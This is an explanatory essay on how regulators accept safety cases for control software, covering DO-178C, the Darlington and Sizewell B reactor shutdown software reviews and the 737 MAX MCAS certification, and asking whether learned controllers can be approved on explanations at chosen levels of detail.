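# How regulators accept safety cases for control software, and whether learned controllers can be accepted on explanations at chosen levels of detail

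## Safety cases, certification and learned controllers

Safety-critical control software runs equipment that can kill people when it goes wrong, such as a reactor's shutdown system, an airliner's flight controls or a driverless car's steering. A regulator usually has to accept such equipment before it enters service. Regulators seldom test the software from scratch. They read the applicant's record of it (the applicant is the organisation seeking approval) and check samples of that record against the actual system. The record is layered, with a broad safety claim at the top and code and test logs at the bottom, and few people read all of it.

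Engineers worked out this arrangement for software that people write line by line. They now also build learned controllers, which is control software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data or from trial and error. A learned controller is typically a neural network, a long list of numbers that nobody chose individually. An applicant can still describe what the network does at a chosen level of detail, for example with a rule of thumb, a decision tree or a map of which inputs matter. Whether a regulator can approve a controller based on such a description is an open question, and it is hard to think about without knowing what the older kind of evidence was for.

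### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, takes it apart into a claim (the property the applicant wants to establish), evidence about the system's design and construction, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. ("Assurance case" is the wider term; a safety case is an assurance case about safety.)

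People often leave the argument out of a safety case. The argument explains why evidence, such as test reports, should convince anyone of a claim, such as "the brakes are safe". It is almost never a proof. Rushby calls most steps in such arguments inductive, meaning that each one strongly supports its conclusion but leaves some room for doubt. Some official definitions require the argument to be "compelling". Two NASA researchers, Holloway and Graydon (2018), object in *Explicate '78* that this builds the verdict into the definition, since a bad safety case is still a safety case and a reviewer has to be able to reject it.

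Many applicants draw the argument as a diagram, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association, maintains the definition, and its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the shapes. A rectangle holds a goal, GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, a short note on how the goals below it together support the goal above. A circle holds a solution, a reference to a piece of evidence. Solid-headed arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows attach background such as context and assumptions.

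This small example consists mostly of sample elements from that standard. The top rectangle reads "The control system is acceptably safe." An arrow leads down to a parallelogram that reads "Argue by eliminating every hazard." A box to the side gives the context, which is a list of the hazards the team has identified, and an oval marked A states the assumption that the list covers every credible hazard. Each hazard has its own rectangle below the parallelogram, and the first reads "Hazard H1 cannot occur." An arrow leads from that rectangle to a circle labelled "Fault tree for hazard H1". A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

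A hostile reader should first check the assumption in the oval. An assumption in GSN by definition has no evidence under it, and this one applies to everything below the strategy, so one forgotten hazard invalidates the whole case however good the fault trees are. The drawing is useful because it makes this weakness easy to find, but it doesn't fix it, and SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument.

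### Two kinds of acceptance rule

An acceptance rule is a law, standard or regulator's guide that sets what evidence is enough for approval. Under an evidence-listing rule, the regulator lists the documents, reviews and tests it requires, and the applicant provides them. Under a goal-setting rule, the regulator states the result it requires, such as an acceptably low risk, and the applicant must argue, usually in a safety case, that the evidence it has chosen demonstrates that result.

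Evidence lists grew out of accident investigation. Investigators found out what had gone wrong, committees wrote down practices that would have prevented it, and assurance came to mean showing that one had followed those practices. Rushby thinks this works well when people apply it diligently, as with building codes. But the list encodes past experience, so it can miss the hazards of a new kind of machine. A goal-setting rule can accommodate a new machine, but the reviewer then has to judge an argument, which is harder than checking items off a list. Rushby says there is no generally agreed method for assessing inductive arguments, and that people who have worked on a safety case for months tend to notice the evidence that confirms it.

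Real rules blur the distinction. The aviation software standard DO-178C is mostly a list of objectives, and an applicant may propose activities other than those it describes for meeting them. The standard is not strictly compulsory. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats it as an acceptable means of compliance. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who uses the standard should satisfy every objective for the software's level. An applicant may also propose a different method, with a rationale showing that it meets the same objectives. Rushby points out that this is awkward because the standard contains no explicit rationale for its own methods, so the applicant has nothing to compare the substitute with.

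### DO-178C and its layers

DO-178C is the best-known model of layered evidence. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, produced the first edition in 1982 and the current one in 2011. Its layers run from intention down to machine instructions. An invented landing-gear warning shows how they connect:

1. **System requirements** state what the aircraft function must do. *Warn the crew if the aircraft is low and the wheels are up.*
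2. **High-level requirements** state what the software must do. *Sound the horn within one second when altitude is below 800 feet and the gear is not locked down.*
3. **Low-level requirements**, together with a software architecture, are detailed enough for a programmer to code from without further information. *Every 50 milliseconds, compare the altitude reading with 800 and read the gear switch; if both conditions hold for three cycles running, switch on the horn.*
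4. **Source code** is the text the programmer writes, here a few lines with an "if" in them.
5. **Executable object code** is what the compiler makes of that text and what the aircraft's computer runs.

Trace links are records that tie each item to the items in the layers above and below it. They must work in both directions, so that a reviewer can follow them down to check that every requirement has code and a test, and up to check that nothing was added without a requirement. If a line of code traces to no requirement, either someone forgot to write the requirement or the line should not be there. Some low-level requirements legitimately have no parent, such as the three-cycle delay above, which is a designer's choice. The developers must pass these "derived" requirements to the people doing the aircraft's safety assessment, who can judge whether the choice creates a hazard.

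Structural coverage testing is a second check for code that no requirement calls for. The team writes its tests from the requirements and then measures how much of the code those tests exercised. The measure is stricter for software whose failure would be more serious. For the gear warning, statement coverage requires only a test in which the horn sounds, since that runs every line. Decision coverage also requires a test in which the horn stays silent. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. Together they show that altitude and gear position can each change the outcome alone. The team must explain any code that the requirements-based tests don't reach.

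Reviewers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have long audited software projects at four stages: when the plans exist, when much of the design and code exists, when testing is well under way, and at completion. FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own software reviewers, outlines 22 kinds of project record, from the opening plan for certification to the closing summary. Nobody at the agency reads all of these records for a big system. A reviewer picks some requirements, follows their trace links to the code and test results, and judges the rest from that sample.

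### Assurance levels and the 10⁻⁹ target

How much of this an applicant must do depends on the assurance level, a grade based on how bad a failure would be. The aircraft's safety assessment sets the level before the software work begins. The objective counts below and the failure rates for Levels A to C come from Rapita Systems, a vendor of avionics testing tools. The failure rate for Level D comes from Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification*.

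| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | none | 0 |

SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* says that "catastrophic" can mean many deaths and the loss of the aircraft. The target is at most one such failure per billion flight hours. Regulators call this "extremely improbable", which the training firm Sassofia (2024) explains as a failure nobody expects to see in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of one type. For example, a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years log 90 million hours, so at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour the expected number of failures is 0.09.

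No test campaign can confirm a number like that, because one test rig running day and night would need about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. For mechanical and electronic parts, engineers can combine known component failure rates, and the FAA's guidance on system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers the calculation of average probability per flight hour. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022) states that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such mistakes. The industry settled for disciplined development instead.

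The table pairs the number of objectives at each level with a target probability of failure, and Rushby calls the connection between the two a conundrum. Going from Level B to Level A adds two objectives and lowers the target probability of failure a hundredfold. The counts understate the difference between levels, because at higher levels people other than the developers must carry out more of the checks, but no one has derived one column from the other.

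To find the reasoning missing from DO-178C, Holloway and Graydon rewrote the standard as an explicit assurance case, level by level, keeping as close as they could to its wording. At Level D, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It rests on two supporting claims: the high-level requirements faithfully refine the system requirements, and the object code satisfies the high-level requirements. The argument does not include low-level requirements until Level C. Holloway and Graydon often found no reason, in the standard or its companion volume of explanations, why a given set of objectives should be sufficient, so they had to state that meeting the objectives is enough. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) reports that the committee's terms of reference included documenting a rationale for every objective, but that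 the text arrived too late to help settle the debates over the wording.

The best defence of the standard is its record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software in DO-178C's sense. They had traced some to faulty requirements that the software carried out correctly, which the standard does not cover. Holloway and Graydon's reconstructed argument also depends on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements. If either is wrong, even perfect code won't make the system safe. The record also comes from software that people wrote and other people could read, so it offers limited assurance about any other kind.

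### Where the layers break

Suppose a team replaces the landing-gear warning with a neural network. They collect thousands of recorded approaches, label each moment "warn" or "stay silent", and run a training program that adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. Each unit in a typical network computes something like max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are its inputs and the w's and b are numbers set by training, and passes the result to other units. A small network has thousands of these numbers.

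The top two layers still apply to a neural network. It can have a system requirement and a high-level requirement that states how often the warning must be right and under what conditions. The bottom layer also still applies, because the program that multiplies and adds is ordinary code. The problem is with the low-level requirements in between, because no single weight represents "800 feet". Training adjusts the weights together to reduce the total error, so the 800-foot boundary, if the network has learned one, is spread over many weights that also affect everything else the network does. A reviewer therefore cannot trace a low-level requirement to a single weight.

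An applicant could trace every requirement to the whole network, which would be accurate but useless, because the links wouldn't show the reviewer where to look. The upward check, from the network's parts back to the requirements, suffers more. With enough data, the applicant can test whether the network does what the requirements demand, but can no longer go through its parts and determine what each one is for. Classifying the weights as a parameter data item, DO-178C's term for a table of values that the code reads, wouldn't solve this problem. Such a table must be correct and complete, and to check that, someone has to know what each value should be.

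Coverage testing is also uninformative for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100 per cent. Full coverage of the hand-written gear warning showed that the tests had reached every branch of the logic, but a network's logic isn't in its branches. They add that teams train networks on powerful computers and run them on small airborne ones, and slight numerical differences between the two can change the behaviour unless someone controls for them.

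The standards bodies took up this problem officially in SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which reviews whether existing aerospace standards fit machine learning, and they have been drafting a new standard since. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing to the FAA on that draft, describes much the same gap as above, in that the machine develops the low-level design and nobody can trace it directly to functional needs. The draft's first issue goes no higher than Level C and covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once in service. It excludes controllers that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) at any level. The briefing gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. The page also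 lists a study of what reinforcement learning would need, due in June 2027.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), goes further, arguing that AI systems undermine nearly every premise of the classical safety case because developers discover what a model can do only after training it. Much of the argument concerns chatbots and similar products, which suppliers may change without notice. A flight controller with frozen weights doesn't have that problem, and its inputs are a handful of sensor readings instead of arbitrary text, but it still has the traceability gap.

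One learned function already has an accepted route to approval. Collins Aerospace built a small network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a slower conventional calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues (Cofer works at Collins) report that the FAA approved a case-specific method of showing compliance, based on the network's declared operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results against its requirements. The FAA did not relax its rigour because the network was a small part of a larger system. But the function is Level D and only advises the pilot, who can ignore it. At Level D, DO-178C does not require tracing low-level requirements or measuring structural coverage, so a learned network's difficulty in meeting those objectives hardly matters, and the approval gives little evidence about what would be accepted at Level A.

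For harder cases, the FAA has told industry that it wants evidence about the finished network more than about the process that made it: how closely its output matches the expected output, how much error to expect in use, how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data covered the whole range of valid inputs. These measurements are useful, but they describe the network from outside, so a reviewer who wants to know why it warned, or what else it might do, has to rely on an explanation. The explanation will be simpler than the network, since otherwise it would be no easier to read than the weights, so the applicant has to demonstrate its fidelity (how closely it matches what the controller really does).

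### Who reads the evidence

How simple an explanation may be depends on who is reading and what that person has to decide.

| Reader | Decision | What the decision turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Certification specialist at the regulator | Does the submission satisfy the acceptance rule? | Plans, summaries, and samples followed down to code and tests |
| Independent assessor | Does the argument hold, and is the evidence sound? | The full argument, with freedom to open any part of it |
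| Operator, such as an airline | Where, when and with what training may staff use the system? | Operating limits, known weaknesses, maintenance needs |
| Pilot | Follow this output now, or override it? | A reason that takes seconds to grasp |
| Accident investigator | Why did the system do that, on that day? | Recorded inputs and the exact software version |

SCSC recommends its diagrams for developers, engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities, who have time to study a diagram, whereas a pilot does not. EASA's draft guidance sorts the audiences for explanations into groups and separates what an engineer needs during development from what a user needs in operation. One document can serve several of these readers if its branches can be collapsed, as in NASA's safety case for its Swift aircraft, so that a manager can read the top level and an assessor can open the branches.

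A summary that suits one reader can mislead another. "The network warns when the aircraft is low with its gear up" is about right for a pilot, but it omits the approaches on which the network should warn and doesn't, which an assessor needs to find. An investigator needs to explain one event, not average behavior. With conventional code, an investigator who has the recorded inputs can step through the program to the line that made the decision, then follow the trace links to the requirement behind it. An investigator can also reproduce a network's output from the same inputs, but won't find a line of code that made the decision.

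## Reactor shutdown software at Darlington and Sizewell B

Regulators do not accept conventional code just because a reviewer can read it. In the late 1980s, a Canadian utility had nearly finished its Darlington nuclear station and had the source code of the shutdown software and a large file of test results, but for more than two years the regulator would not agree that the software was fit to use. A British utility had a similar argument over Sizewell B soon afterwards. Nuclear regulators are now trying to apply lessons from such cases to machine learning.

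### Why Darlington's regulator refused

The Darlington station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, and each reactor has two independent shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Each system has three channels with their own sensors and acts when two of the three agree. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes these as the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to run on software, so the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no experience of judging one.

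The fullest account is in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993), which draws on interviews with people on both sides. The programs were short. The first shutdown system had about 2,500 executable lines, in files that were nearly nine-tenths comments. Ontario Hydro, the utility, and AECL, the state-owned company that developed the systems, had expected computers to save about a million Canadian dollars and make late design changes easier.

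In 1982 the board had no objection in principle, but it later lost confidence. A 1985 audit found that the developers were departing from their own development plan, and the board worried that they had started coding before issuing the specification. In 1987 its reviewers found discrepancies in the documents and could not tell whether the software implemented the requirements correctly.

The developers had tested the software extensively, with at least one test for every statement in the functional specification. But the specification mixed English with pseudocode (an informal imitation of a programming language) and deliberately left room for engineering judgement. A test based on an ambiguous sentence can pass because the tester and the programmer misread it in the same way. Reading the code showed only what the program did, so it couldn't confirm that this was what the reactor's engineers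 wanted.

The board hired David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Queen's University in Ontario, who concluded that the documentation made a proper review impossible. On a visit to the station, he asked to see the results of one test and found a discrepancy. Staff were processing the results by hand and had fallen months behind.

Parnas wanted the developers to restructure the software using information hiding, a design method that confines each decision likely to change to a single module. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused. They said their code had a good history and imitated the hardware logic of an older station, so a rewrite might add new faults. This argument was reasonable, but the outside specialists whom the board consulted in four countries all advised that there might be a serious problem. In November 1988, Ontario Hydro's internal review found that the software did not meet its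 original design standards. By January 1989 the two sides were deadlocked. Parnas then proposed a way to inspect the code largely as it was.

### Inspection by tables

The inspection had to show that the code did what the specification required and that it did nothing else. Three teams divided the work:

1. The first team, never more than three people, rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables, in a style that US Navy researchers had developed for the software of an attack aircraft.
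2. The second team started from the code. For each subprogram it wrote a "program function table", which gives the outputs purely in terms of the inputs and, where necessary, their previous values.
3. The third team compared the two sets of tables and listed every difference.

An invented trip condition shows how this catches an error. ("Trip" is the industry's word for an automatic shutdown.) The trip signal should come on when coolant pressure reaches 10.5 megapascals and go off when pressure has fallen to 10.3. In between it should stay as it was, so that it doesn't flicker when the pressure hovers near the limit. The programmer has written: *if pressure is greater than 10.5, switch the signal on; otherwise, if it is less than 10.3, switch it off.*

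| Coolant pressure (MPa) | Trip signal in the requirements table | Trip signal in the table derived from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10.3 | Off | Off |
| Exactly 10.3 | Off | As before |
| Between 10.3 and 10.5 | As before | As before |
| Exactly 10.5 | On | As before |
| Above 10.5 | On | On |

The tables disagree in two rows. At 10.3 the code may keep the reactor shut down slightly longer than necessary, which is safe, but at 10.5 it may fail to shut the reactor down. If the sensor reports pressure in steps of 0.1, a reading of exactly 10.5 is quite likely, yet a tester who tried 10.0, 10.4 and 10.6 would see nothing wrong. Comparing the tables also exposes extra functions in the code. For example, if the code contained a maintenance switch that suppressed the trip, the derived table would have a row with no counterpart in the requirements.

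At Darlington, Ontario Hydro's safety division resolved the discrepancies, and the developers changed the code only where they saw a safety concern. Representatives of the utility and AECL then presented the results to the board in a walkthrough. Richard Taylor, a consultant to the board, checked the proofs, ended up writing many of his own, and questioned the utility wherever their results differed.

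A program function table describes the code at a chosen level of abstraction. It keeps the relation between inputs and outputs but omits temporary variables and the order of the steps. Another analyst can check the table's fidelity with algebra, by substituting the expressions again and seeing whether the same table results. Because the abstraction has limits, the analysts had to examine concurrent processes separately.

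The people Craigen and colleagues interviewed thought the old specification, written in English, was easier to understand casually, but that the tables gave a far better real understanding. Newcomers took a couple of days to become familiar with the notation and a couple of months to become proficient.

### What the inspection cost and found

The work took about 35 person-years. At one point 25 to 30 people were working on it, mainly using Microsoft Excel. Completion was always "two weeks away", and one contractor, Alan Wassyng, who came for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. The specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders for each of the two shutdown systems.

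Verification took a quarter of the roughly 16 million Canadian dollars that the shutdown computers cost. The delay was far more expensive. Interest payments ran at 20 million dollars a month, and the estimates of the delay range from two or three months to a year, so even the shortest one cost about ten times as much as the verification. (Parnas noted that vibration and bearing problems were holding the station up as well.)

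The participants disagree about what the review achieved for its cost. Dominic Chan of AECL, who led the work on the requirements tables, recalled no major discrepancies and thought the proofs did little except convince the board. Parnas said the review found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, and traced it to an ambiguity in the documentation. Craigen and colleagues conclude that the developers changed the code in a few cases where safety was an issue. After hiring the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, the utility commissioned a separate fault tree analysis. It found no error that could lead to a hazard but prompted 42 changes.

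The severity of the errors is disputed, but the inspection let the board check the utility's statements about the code, which it could not do before. The board licensed full-power operation in February 1990. The letter called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term", and told Ontario Hydro to have it redesigned. The board was worried about maintenance, because the inspection applied to one fixed version and any change might require repeating the whole inspection. The licence therefore allowed no changes to the shutdown systems.

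The redesign made the software easier to check. Engineers compared the design with the requirements and then the code with the design, instead of comparing the code directly with the requirements. Lawford and Wassyng report that custom tools turned the tables into theorems for PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and that the engineers used PVS to verify most of the functional requirements. The engineers also specified constants as ranges. If they proved the pressure trip correct for any limit from 10.2 to 10.8, for example, an operator could change the limit within that range without a new proof.

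The regulators audited the result by picking a slice, a thread of related items running through the documents, and walking through it with the developers. American aviation reviewers sample in a similar way. Wassyng and colleagues recommend choosing the slice only after development has finished, because developers who can't predict it have to get everything right. They took part in this history and are not neutral about it, but they sensibly add that a slice is enough only if the regulator already trusts the people and the process behind the rest.

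### Sizewell B and its backup

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, was the first British reactor with a computerised primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. The system has four redundant channels and acts when two of them signal that it should. Besides comparing readings with limits, its software calculates quantities such as how close the coolant is to boiling in a way that would let the fuel overheat, according to Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*.

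The inspectors did not have to rely on this system alone. A minister told the British Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults, while a secondary system without computers would cover "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

The reasoning behind this division is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a common fault happens once a year and the primary system fails on one demand in 10,000. The reactor would then face that fault without protection about once in 10,000 years. Adding an independent backup that fails on one demand in 1,000 would reduce this to once in 10 million years. If a rare fault happens once in 10,000 years, the primary system alone would reduce unprotected faults to once in 100 million years, so no backup is needed to do better. But protection against rare faults then depends entirely on the estimate of the software's failure rate being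 right.

Members of the government's advisory committee disputed this dependence. According to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992), they feared that such complex software would contain undetected design faults, and that the backup did not cover every fault. The inspectorate had asked Nuclear Electric, the operator, to consider extending the backup as a "prudent" measure. Nuclear Electric denied that the backup was inadequate and said it would meet its legal duty to reduce risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

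The evidence for the software came partly from analysis and partly from tests. Static analysis examines a program without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes work that, like Darlington's inspection, started with code someone else had already written. The analysts used a tool called MALPAS. AtkinsRéalis, the engineering firm with exclusive rights to MALPAS, lists Sizewell B among its earlier assessments of reactor protection software and has since taken on a larger formal proof for Hinkley Point C (AtkinsRéalis, 2020). Ward also cites a paper by two Nuclear Electric engineers on showing that the program stored in memory chips is equivalent to its source code. This equivalence matters because a faulty compiler can turn correct source code into wrong instructions.

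Dynamic testing runs the finished system on simulated emergencies, and enough tests can support a numerical limit on its failure rate. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1 in 10,000, that chance drops to 1 per cent at about 46,000 tests, so 46,000 tests without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that the true rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000. At five minutes a test, one rig would need about 160 days, so this target is practical to test, unlike aviation's 10⁻⁹.

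The result holds only if the simulated emergencies resemble the real ones in kind and proportion. Britain's present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the 46,000 figure in its guidance and treats 1 in 10,000 as the best that can generally be justified for a single computer-based safety system. It allows for a lower figure if software engineering improves.

### Production excellence and independent confidence-building

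Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a parliamentary answer, gives an early form of the British rule. The inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation without an acceptable safety case, and it wanted excellence of production, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, contains the current version and arranges the evidence in two "legs".

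Production excellence is the argument that the developers built the system well. It covers recognised design standards, a quality management system and a test programme that checks every function. Independent confidence-building is the argument that a team with no ties to the supplier has checked the final software and found no significant faults. The team also assesses the supplier's tests, and its own methods should preferably differ from the supplier's. For the most important systems, someone independent of that team also has to justify the choice of checks.

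The two legs address different doubts. Good developers make mistakes, and a clean inspection may only mean that the inspectors looked in the wrong places. An applicant can sometimes make up for weaker evidence in one leg by strengthening the other, but ONR wants both to be sound.

When production is weak, the inspector identifies the specific weakness and expects "compensating activities" that address it. For example, if programmers started before the specification was ready, the applicant might reconstruct the specification and compare the code with it. The applicant can't also count this work as independent confidence-building. An applicant who uses the same technique for both purposes has to apply it in a meaningfully different way each time, for instance by using a second static analysis tool.

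If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the applicant must correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. The process must be re-examined because the faults are evidence that it lets errors through.

Canada did not use this rule at Darlington, but it helps explain the odd licence. The software's production was weak, and the tables compensated for that well enough to let the reactor start. They could not make badly structured code safe for engineers to maintain.

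The backup at Sizewell B also influenced ONR's guidance. Where the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of them uses a computer, ONR says another should not use one.

### Regulators turn to machine learning

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out principles and is neither a requirement nor guidance. It sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the system has. The hardest cases are those where both are high. The regulators' example is AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, where a person may not have time to check an output before the plant acts on it.

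They point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of present systems and readily notice when one misbehaves, whereas many AI systems give the user little information about how they produced an output. They therefore suggest using the simplest technology that will do the job, and putting conventional systems around an AI component to limit the effects of its failure.

The paper also states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is slightly overstated, because the 46,000-test calculation makes no assumption about how the software works internally and would apply to a neural network that read a few pressure and temperature sensors. The calculation needs a realistic sample of demands and the correct answer for each one. These are feasible to obtain for a pressure trip but very hard for a camera watching a busy site, so the regulators'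 statement is fair for most uses companies are likely to propose.

The work that followed has mostly stayed away from reactor control:

- **United States.** In June 2023 the American regulator, the NRC, began checking whether its existing rules could accommodate AI. Its report, published in October 2024, covered the regulations and more than 500 guides and found them generally sufficient. That means an applicant could submit an AI system under the existing rules. It doesn't say what evidence would win approval. A later project with France and Germany concerns language software for sorting event reports.
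- **Britain.** ONR (2025) announced about £261,000 for a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which a regulator and companies work through possible uses together. It ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and focused on computer vision and data classification. In its findings, ONR (2026) concluded that companies could safely pursue a wider range of uses than they had first proposed within the existing framework. A handbook is on the way, with a formal review a year later.
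- **International.** Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants drew up a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time.

### Which leg a trained model strains most

The most direct application of the two-leg rule to AI is in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR. Adelard expects AI systems to face both legs, like any other computer-based system, and finds that both are difficult for them to satisfy.

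Production excellence relies on settled good practice, and AI development is still too experimental to have much of it. A written standard might not solve this, because conventional good practice works by letting reviewers catch errors from one stage of development at the next, as when they compare code with a design. In training, the data act as the specification and an algorithm does the rest, so reviewers have no intermediate design to check.

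For the independent leg, analysts can still prove that the ordinary code running the model won't crash, but they can often test the trained model itself only from outside. Adelard adds that a model's output can jump unexpectedly between neighbouring inputs, so correct outputs for two inputs don't guarantee a correct output for an input between them. Tables like Darlington's avoid this problem because one row can cover a whole range of inputs. In the invented example, the middle row covers every pressure between 10.3 and 10.5.

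On this evidence, a trained model causes the most difficulty for independent confidence-building. ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on deterministic methods such as code analysis, with statistical tests in support, and much of that analysis is not possible for a trained model. One could argue that the production leg suffers more, since it loses its method for removing errors while independent testers can still run their 46,000 tests, but ONR gives such tests only a supporting role. The usual remedy for weak production adds to the difficulty because it relies on examining the product more closely, as happened at Darlington in response to a poor development record. Nobody yet knows how to do this well for a neural network.

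Changes to a learned model are also harder to manage. The Darlington licence froze the code because a small edit might have required a new inspection. Adelard warns that when developers retrain a model to correct one error, they alter its behaviour across all inputs and are likely to introduce other errors.

The consultancy Adelard suggests in a companion document, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), that ONR consider replacing the two legs for such systems with more detailed claims, each with its own argument and evidence. It recommends starting with uses that have minimal effect on safety. A later stage could include a learned trip function with a conventional system or an operator as a backup, much as Sizewell B's primary system had a secondary one. The learned function would still need some assurance of its own, because every false alarm would shut the plant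 down. For safety-critical uses, Adelard expects the choice to narrow to models that people can explain, with some loss of performance.

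## The Boeing 737 MAX and what its reviewers were told about MCAS

Darlington's regulator held up the licence because it could not follow the evidence for the shutdown software. The FAA had a similarly scattered record for MCAS, a software function on the Boeing 737 MAX, but accepted it and certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, wrong readings from a sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

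The MCAS code did what its requirements specified. The mistakes were in deciding what the software should do and how bad its failure would be, and DO-178C covers neither decision.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX is a version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of the previous version, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. In one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, the pilot felt the control column slacken, although the rules require smooth resistance. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings. When those didn't solve the problem, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

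MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which tilts as a whole. A pilot who pulls on the column moves only the elevators, the hinged panels along its rear edge, and a stabiliser tilted far enough can overpower them. The version in service at the time of the crashes went through these steps:

1. It read the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) from one of the two sensors on the nose. On the next flight it used the other one. It did not compare them.
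2. If the flaps were up, a pilot was flying by hand and the angle was above a threshold, it tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose, at 0.27 degrees per second.
3. It stopped after 2.5 degrees at most, or earlier if the pilot pressed the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser.
4. If the reading was still too high about five seconds after the pilot released the switches, it started again.

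With a sensor stuck on a high reading, the software kept returning to step 2 until someone cut the power to the trim motor. On the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation and had less power, and a pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

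### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

MCAS on the 737 MAX originally worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline passengers seldom experience, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

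The tail moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so the old limit would have stopped a mistaken activation after about two seconds, whatever the pilot did. The new limit let it run for about nine seconds. How far the tail moved now depended on how quickly the pilot reacted, which made the assumption about pilots' reaction time much more important.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the fullest account of which documents Boeing updated after it expanded MCAS to low speeds. The FAA set up the review team with members from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing updated the software requirements. Revision C contained only high-speed values, Revision D added the low-speed ones, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. But Boeing did not update the safety assessment to cover the revisions after C, and the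 team saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of them. The certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that it met the rules, did not describe the expansion either.

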